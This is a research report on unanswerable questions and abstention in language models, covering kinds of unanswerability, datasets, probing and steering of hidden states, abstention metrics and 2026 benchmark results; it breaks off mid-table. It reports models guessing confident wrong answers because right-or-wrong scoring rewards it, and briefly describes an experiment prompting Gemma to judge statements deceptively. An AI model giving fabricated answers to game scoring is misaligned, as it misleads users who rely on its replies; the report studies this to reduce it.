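# Internal signals of unanswerable questions and their use for abstention in language models

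## What makes a question unanswerable, and what could a model's internal state show about it?

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, and a chatbot built on one will continue almost any question with something that looks like an answer. Some questions have no reliable answer. The right reply to those is abstention, which means withholding an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by naming what is missing. Models often answer anyway. Researchers who look at the numbers inside a model while it processes such a question have repeatedly found that they differ from the numbers an answerable question produces, even where the reply gives no hint of it. Whether anyone can turn that difference into dependable abstention is an open problem, and part of the difficulty is that questions lack answers for quite different reasons. Here are five such questions:

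- Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. How many do they have together?
- "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" (about a passage that mentions the treaty but never names it)
- "How many eyes does the sun have?"
- What is cot(−540°)?
- "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?"

The points puzzle leaves out a number. If Eric has *e* points, then Mark has 1.5*e*, Samanta has 1.5*e* + 8, and the total is 4*e* + 8, which is 48 if *e* is 10 and 408 if *e* is 100. For *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) had annotators edit solvable school problems into unanswerable ones like this.

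The treaty question is unanswerable because the paragraph it accompanies, on American wildlife law, doesn't contain the needed information. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write such questions so that the passage also contained a tempting wrong answer, which here is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

The sun question rests on a false premise. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) define such questions by the false fact that the questioner must take for granted, here that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't assume this, so the answer is no.

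A formal rule excludes every answer to the cotangent question, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is zero. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) calls this structural impossibility and reports that models sometimes answer "0" anyway. The question about transport in 2050 comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which collected unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora.

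The best reply depends on the question. Someone who knows Eric's score can supply it and make the points puzzle answerable, and a better document would give the treaty's name. The sun question calls for a correction. No further information would help with the cotangent question, and a model can only explain that nobody knows the answer to the question about 2050.

Researchers have no standard list of these reasons, or grounds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which uses the phrase "ground of unanswerability", distinguishes questions that omit information, supplied contexts that omit it, and matters that no one knows. Du and Hu also use three classes: structural impossibility, false premises and "epistemic" unanswerability, which means that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Kamiński and colleagues use "epistemic" to mean that nobody knows the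 answer, so the two papers' "epistemic" classes cover different questions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pools 20 datasets, uses six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale facts, subjective matters, a context that lacks key details, and a question whose intent is unclear. It distinguishes unknown answers from deficient contexts by whether more detail would help. For example, a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give only needs to add the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the six scenarios overlap and leave gaps.

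### Answers that exist but that a model lacks

The answer to "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" is in any encyclopedia, but a given model may be unable to answer because its training text seldom mentions him. The example comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention.

This boundary depends on the model. Yin and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on questions that Wikipedia can answer. The small text-ada-001 got 2.48% right, while GPT-4, tested only on a sample, got 42.64%. So a large share of these questions are answerable for GPT-4 but not for text-ada-001. The boundary also depends on training dates. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question about current facts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among their models, so the label stops applying when a newer model comes out.

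This has a practical consequence for research. People can label the points puzzle once, and the label holds for every model. To label what a model doesn't know, a researcher has to quiz that particular model and sort the questions by its replies. (Labels of the "nobody knows" kind can also go out of date, since unsolved problems sometimes get solved, but they go out of date for all models at once.)

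Wen and colleagues place both cases in a scheme with three perspectives. The query perspective covers problems with the question or its context. The model knowledge perspective covers what the model is unlikely to get right. The human values perspective covers requests where an answer could do harm and requests for the model's own opinions. In the formal version, *x* is the query and *y* is the model's draft reply. A function *a*(*x*) rates from 0 to 1 how answerable the query is, *c*(*x*, *y*) rates the model's confidence in its draft, and *h* rates how well the query and draft accord with human values. The system abstains if any of these is 0 and answers if all are 1. In all other cases, it follows a rule the designer chooses for combining the three ratings. The formal version separates unanswerable questions from the model's ignorance by making *a* depend only on the query and *c* depend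 on the draft as well.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, illustrate the three perspectives with pairs of questions that differ in one slot:

| Perspective | The model should abstain or refuse | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Model knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
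| Human values | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

The question about who wrote the invented novel is an awkward example of the limits of a model's knowledge, because no model could name the author and the question could equally be classed as having a false premise.

The query perspective is central to this report and covers all five opening questions. Model knowledge is closely related, and studies often mix the two. Human values matter here mainly for comparison. Wen and colleagues count declining a harmful request as abstention, but a separate name, safety refusal, is useful because a model that declines to explain lock-picking may be able to explain it.

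### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence rests on a handful of question sets.

- SQuAD 2.0, from Rajpurkar and colleagues, adds 53,775 questions that a given paragraph does not answer to an older set of answerable ones.
- MuSiQue has questions that take two to four steps, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"; Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, make unanswerable versions by removing the paragraphs that support a step.
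- SelfAware, from Yin and colleagues, has 1,032 questions without a definite answer and 2,337 with one.
- KUQ, short for Known-Unknown Questions, has 6,884 questions, and Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, had crowdworkers write the unknown half.
- UMWP, from Sun and colleagues, has 5,200 school maths problems, half of them unanswerable.
- SUM consists of competition maths problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrote to make them unsolvable, under instructions from Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.
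- FalseQA, from Hu and colleagues, pairs 2,365 false-premise questions with minimally edited versions whose premise is true.

All of these datasets have flaws. Some mix different reasons for a question being unanswerable. About a sixth of KUQ's unknown questions are ambiguous and 15% contain a false assumption, so Kamiński and colleagues dropped both categories before using the dataset. SelfAware includes some maths problems that have more in common with the points puzzle than with questions about the mysteries of the universe. Labels can also be wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their "unanswerable" questions and found that 7% had an answer. When two of SUM's creators checked a sample by hand, they found that about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were correct.

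A subtler problem is that the answerable and unanswerable questions in a dataset may differ in wording. SelfAware and KUQ, for example, take their answerable questions from quiz and reading-comprehension sets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and in either set it ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one about 94% of the time. A signal found inside a model with such data might therefore reflect the style of the question and have little to do with answerability. Using pairs that differ by a small edit largely removes these wording cues. On SUM and on a paired version of MuSiQue, the same word-frequency method did no better than guessing.

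### Hidden states, probes and steering

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Itai and colleagues study, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a 20-token question produces 720 hidden states. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Researchers usually examine the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because only that token can draw on the whole question before the model starts its reply.

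A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's hidden state. Kamiński and colleagues run each question through the model once, without generating a reply, and store the hidden states. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the question is unanswerable. They learn the weights from labelled questions and test the probe on questions not used for fitting. The model itself is unchanged. Probing is older than chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a boom between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed networks for properties such as sentence length and grammatical category.

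A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with, for example, 2,560 dimensions. States for unanswerable questions may tend to lie further along some direction in this space than states for answerable ones. Researchers often find such a direction by subtracting the average state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They disagree about whether questions that are unanswerable for different reasons share the same direction.

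A single number in a hidden state seldom has a clear meaning, because it may help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the state as a list of sparse features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. A researcher can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. The rewriting loses some information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and the states rebuilt from it had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction.

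Steering changes the hidden state instead of only observing it. While the model runs, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction and checks whether the replies change. If adding the direction makes the model abstain more and subtracting it makes the model abstain less, the direction has some causal influence on abstention. Researchers commonly repeat the run with a random direction of the same size, to rule out that any change of that size would have the same effect. They also check that the text is still coherent, because a large change can make a model repeat one word.

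### A readable signal may go unused

A successful probe shows that someone can predict answerability from the hidden state, but not that the model's reply depends on the same information. This distinction is easy to miss, partly because "the model knows" is convenient shorthand. Du and Hu use the phrase only to mean that a simple method can recover the signal before the reply begins.

Replies alone already suggest such a gap. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it answered that they are, but when they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it answered no. The model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it to answer the first question. Three other large models of the time gave essentially the same pair of replies.

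Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists among the method's main limitations that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Some of the studies he reviews altered the information a probe had found, then observed what the model did. One found that the model used the features the probe had identified, while another found that it often didn't.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the mismatch in more detail. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, factual statements and told it to judge them deceptively. Using an existing probe for truth, they ranked the model's sparse features in two ways: by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and by how strongly a small change in it would shift the model between "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's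 answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally large set that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The experiment tested one model and concerned truth, so its percentages are weak evidence about unanswerable questions. An overlap of 12 is also about twenty times what chance would give, so the probe was partly right. Still, the experiment sets a sensible standard for everything that follows. A high probe score is evidence of a signal, but showing that a model acts on it requires intervening, by steering or removing features, and seeing the replies change.

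### How researchers score abstention

Two rates describe how a model behaves. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Coverage is the share of all questions that it answers. Take an invented set of 100 questions:

| | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Total |
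|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 28 | – | 12 | 40 |
| Answerable | 6 | 45 | 9 | 60 |

The abstention rate is 28/40, or 70%, and the over-abstention rate is 6/60, or 10%. Coverage is 66%, because the model answers 66 of the 100 questions. Of those 66 answers, 45 (about 68%) are correct.

Papers do not use these names consistently. Itai and colleagues define the two rates as above, while Kirichenko and colleagues call the abstention rate "recall". Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions on which the model abstains, which here would be 34%. Their formula for recall also counts wrong answers to answerable questions against the model, which gives 28/49, or 57%. The same replies can therefore score 70%, 57% or 34%, depending on the definition.

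Abstention rate and coverage are informative only together, because a system that declines every question has a perfect abstention rate and zero coverage. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated that such a system would score 48.9 out of 100 on SQuAD 2.0, while the best system they tested in 2018 scored 66.3.

The usual measure of a probe's scores is AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score than a random answerable one. The invented set contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs, so if the probe orders 2,160 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Acting on the score requires a gate, a rule that stops the normal answer when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unanswerable questions but also blocks more answerable ones. AUROC summarises the probe over all thresholds, so it doesn't show which one to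 choose or how the gate would perform at that threshold.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common unanswerable questions are, which matters a great deal in use. Suppose a gate again abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, but only 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. It abstains correctly 35 times and needlessly 95 times, so about three in four of its abstentions are mistakes, compared with fewer than one in five in the invented set. UMWP, KUQ and the test portion of SQuAD 2.0 are all about half unanswerable, so a gate that does well on them could still annoy people whose questions mostly have answers.

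## How often do current models answer questions they should decline?

How often models abstain when they should varies widely with the kind of question. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, the models nearly always abstained on the "known unknowns" questions from BIG-Bench but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details.

AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions across 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets themselves by taking problems from well-known maths and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. This would reduce the points puzzle to "How many do they have together?" A language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged every reply. It was instructed to count a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was unanswerable. The judge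 was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, so small gaps between models mean little, but its errors can't account for the large gap between the easiest and hardest datasets.

Average abstention hardly changed with model size across the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Accuracy did not reliably go with abstention either, since more accurate models abstained more on school maths problems but less on questions whose answers were out of date. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain raised abstention rates with little loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. Some of the failure therefore came from the models' default behaviour, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

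### Results for the models of 2026

The models tested in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. For newer models, the most useful series of results comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention leaves the score unchanged, so the net score runs from −100 to 100.

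Scores have climbed quickly since the first version of the benchmark came out in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra led the Artificial Analysis ranking in early autumn with 44. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

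A net score can hide very different habits. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of right answers and a "hallucination rate": of all the questions a model didn't get right, the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. Any two of the three figures determine the third, which makes it possible to fill in this table:

| Model | Benchmark results from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
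|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version of October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version of October 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 hardly ever abstained. Other models vary just as widely. A blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes June 2026 hallucination rates from the same benchmark: 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At one point in 2026, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it abstained on nearly everything.

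Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September 2026, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. By contrast, Anthropic's mid-2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

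All these numbers concern facts that a model may or may not have learned, so they don't measure how the same models would handle the points puzzle or the question about the sun's eyes. Anthropic tests false premises separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every honesty measure. But a ranking among one company's models doesn't provide an abstention rate, and the broad measurements on unanswerable questions come from older models.

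### Reasoning training and the "hallucination tax"

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they reply. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that earn a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models' abstention was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in maths and science. They also cut off the working of one of the two, s1.1, at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it solved more problems but abstained less on UMWP's unanswerable ones. (OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.) Doubts often appeared in the working but were missing from the final answer.

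Fine-tuning for reasoning can change several things at once, so Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose as the model learned to imitate example replies and then to match people's preferences, but it fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

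Song and colleagues trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, but a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. After training, the models abstained on at most 8% of UMWP's unanswerable problems, 2% of SUM's and 16% of SelfAware's. Song and colleagues call this loss of abstention the hallucination tax.

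In one of their examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the problem asks which number was erased if the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the integers start at 1, but the unanswerable version leaves this out. A model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now found that infinitely many starting points and lengths would fit, and abstained. Three of the four models reached abstention rates of 79% to 85% on UMWP and 73% to 90% on SUM's test problems. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, reached only 4% and 1%. Accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points on the four larger sets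 of answerable problems, but it fell by up to ten on a fifth set, which has only 40 problems.

So a small change in what earns a reward can restore most of the lost abstention, at least in models of this size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers after training that rewards "I don't know". It is less clear how far the effect carries over to other subjects. The same three models abstained on 70% to 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are mostly not about maths, but all the answerable questions in the study were maths or science problems. The models may have learned to decline factual questions in general, including ones they could have answered.

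### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

Many assistants can search for facts they lack, but search can't answer a question like "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?" In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when there is no answer to find. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and chose answerable questions of similar length and content so that the wording would give fewer clues about which were which. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the questions first without search and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question.

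Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight went from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search did only modest harm to most of these models. The larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it. They did worst on questions with missing context or unclear intent, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" With search, they abstained on only 22% of these, compared with about 60% of questions with unknown answers or false premises.

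Xie and colleagues measured how many tokens models use per correct response, counting a proper abstention as correct. Their token total includes every token the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search. Search doubled the average number of tokens per correct response, from 382 to 765. In a separate test, they raised the number of searches that o4-mini could make from none to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse and its tokens per correct response kept rising.

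Models also abstained more when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question had no answer. Most searches probably don't return such explicit evidence, and a model can build an answer from a passage that only looks relevant.

### Why guessing pays

In November 2025, researchers asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace this behaviour partly to the way a model first learns to predict text. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays, but the usual tests give developers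 little reason to train for this.

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores below an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. The remedy is an old one from exams: take points off for errors. Suppose an abstention earns 0, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and the model's chance of being right is *p*. Answering beats abstaining on average when

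*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% confidence, it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to *t* = 0.5.

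Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When both models were told to always guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

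Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggested doing this in established tests such as SWE-bench, which marks software fixes as right or wrong. In February 2026, to see whether this would change developers' incentives, they tried a safeguard on four models in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

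### Objections, and what the argument leaves open

Stating the penalty didn't make the models good at judging when to answer. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, which is worse than declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when asking questions, so a model that follows explicit rules in a test may still guess in ordinary use.

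The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the preprint, objects that the idea isn't new. That is fair, since Kalai and colleagues cite work on error penalties from 1970, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A more serious gap is that the proof shows guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker, but not that such tests cause models to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They influence models through developers, who choose data and models partly by evaluation scores. The hallucination tax is better evidence that right-or-wrong scoring can cause hallucinations, because there the scoring was the training reward.

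*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, which score replies during training, add to the pressure from benchmarks when they favour detailed and confident text over accurate text. Developers who compete on much the same benchmarks have produced models with hallucination rates from 11% to 94%, so these rates must depend heavily on choices that the incentive argument doesn't describe.

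The scoring argument is also weakest for unanswerable questions, because it assumes that some answer would earn the point. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, so a model that saw no chance of answering correctly would gain nothing by guessing, even with no penalty for wrong answers. A habit of guessing may carry over from answerable questions, but the argument doesn't explain why it would persist in a model that has already detected the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model.

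## Can unanswerability be read from a model's hidden state before it replies?

For questions about a supplied passage, a simple probe can usually predict from the hidden state whether the passage contains the answer. The idea goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, in which Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that makes up an answer still encodes that the question has none.

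Slobodkin and colleagues tested three open models, Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, which have between 11 and 30 billion parameters. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia articles that may answer them. To make NQ questions unanswerable, they gave the model a paragraph from the right article that was close in meaning to the question but didn't answer it. They made MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in much the same way. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting that the passage was off topic.

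Each model and dataset had its own logistic regression, trained on 800 questions, half of them unanswerable. The classifier's input was the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. The prompt contained an instruction to answer the question but no warning that it might be unanswerable.

They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. In the invented set of 100 questions above, recall is 70% and precision is 82% (28/34), so F1 is 76. The table compares the F1 of the models' own replies with that of the probes. The last row shows the F1 of a system that calls every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

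| | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl, replies | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, probe | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2, replies | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Flan-UL2, probe | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, replies | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML, probe | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| Calling everything unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The probes did far better than the replies, but on NQ they beat the last row by only four to six points, because more than two thirds of the NQ test questions were unanswerable. The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are more convincing. As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on the first layer, where the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. Those probes scored between 15 and 48.

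Slobodkin and colleagues then compressed the last layer's states into three dimensions and plotted them. Answerable questions formed one group, and unanswerable questions the model declined formed another. The unanswerable questions it wrongly answered lay between the two groups, which the researchers took as a sign of uncertainty. Some of this pattern is unsurprising, because the last layer's state determines the next token, so a model about to write "unanswerable" should be in a different state from one about to write a name or date. But that doesn't easily explain why the wrongly answered questions were separate from the answerable ones, since the model was about to answer both.

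The models could also use the information when simply told what to reply if a question had no answer. This instruction raised the F1 of their replies to between 54 and 92, and on SQuAD 2.0 the replies then scored slightly higher than the probes.

### How to find a direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) replaced the trained classifier with a linear direction computed by subtraction, and measured the hidden state before the reply began. They used two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA. A model can't answer RepLiQA's questions from memory because they are about documents that people wrote for the dataset and that aren't on the web.

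Every prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Llama abstained on only 57% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 42% of those in RepLiQA, leaving many that a detector could catch.

The method has four steps:

1. Run 1,200 training questions through the model and store the hidden states at the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and each of these positions, average the states *h* separately for unanswerable and answerable questions, and subtract:

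   *v* = mean of *h* (unanswerable) − mean of *h* (answerable)

2. Choose among these candidate directions by steering. Add each *v* to the hidden state at its own layer and position while the model processes a second set of questions, and record the probability *p* that the reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Keep the candidate with the highest steering score:

   steering score = average of [log *p* − log(1 − *p*)]

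3. Score a new question by projecting its hidden state onto the chosen direction. This means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products and dividing by the length of *v*:

   unanswerability score = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

4. Set a threshold on the second set of questions. Each possible threshold flags some share *T* of the unanswerable questions and some share *F* of the answerable ones. The ideal is *T* = 1 and *F* = 0, so choose the threshold that minimises the distance to it:

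   distance = √((1 − *T*)² + *F*²)

The layer chosen in the second step was always near the middle of the model. It was layer 16 of 32 in Llama for all four datasets, and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, and take three unanswerable questions (A to C) and three answerable ones (D to F):

| Question | Hidden state | Score | State in a second dataset | Score |
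|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unanswerable | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | (3.9, 0) | 3.9 |
| B, unanswerable | (3, 2) | 3.0 | (4.5, 2) | 4.5 |
| C, unanswerable | (3.6, 1) | 3.6 | (5.1, 1) | 5.1 |
| D, answerable | (0.4, 1) | 0.4 | (1.9, 1) | 1.9 |
| E, answerable | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| F, answerable | (1.6, 2) | 1.6 | (3.1, 2) | 3.1 |

In the first dataset, the unanswerable states average (3, 1) and the answerable ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). Each state's score is therefore its first number. Any threshold between 1.6 and 2.4 separates the two groups perfectly, and 2 is halfway between their average scores.

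In the second dataset, every state has shifted by (1.5, 0), perhaps because the passages are longer. Every unanswerable question still scores higher than every answerable one, so the AUROC is still 1. But the old threshold of 2 now flags E and F as well as A, B and C, so the over-abstention rate is two in three. Raising the threshold to 3.5 fixes this without changing the direction. A shift of (−1.5, 0) would instead lower the scores of A, B and C to 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1, and the old threshold would catch only C. A shift of (0, 1.5) would not change the scores, because the direction gives no weight to the second number.

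Logistic regression would also separate these six questions, but it can give a different direction from subtraction when something unrelated to answerability affects the states. Suppose differences in passage length spread both groups widely along the diagonal (1, 1). The averages still differ by (2, 0) because the spread affects both groups equally. Logistic regression will give a direction close to (1, −1), since passage length has no effect on scores in that direction. It will classify the questions better than subtraction, but adding (1, −1) to a state would change more than answerability.

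*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression in a study of true and false statements. Subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones classified about as well as logistic regression, and the resulting directions had more influence on the model's output. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI gives a theoretical argument for the same method. An edit stops every linear probe from recovering a yes-or-no property if and only if it removes the difference between the two averages.

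### Results on familiar and new datasets

When the direction and the test questions came from the same dataset, the direction identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma, averaged over the four datasets. A logistic regression trained on the same hidden states identified 87.0% and 86.4%. On unseen datasets, recall fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points for the direction and 30.2 points for the logistic regression.

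Those averages flatter the direction, because recall takes no account of answerable questions that a detector flags by mistake. MuSiQue shows the problem most clearly. The table gives results for Llama, using a direction from one dataset and questions from another, first with the original threshold and then with one reset for the new dataset:

| Direction from | Tested on | Threshold | Unanswerable flagged | Answerable flagged |
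|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Original | 97.9% | 83.6% |
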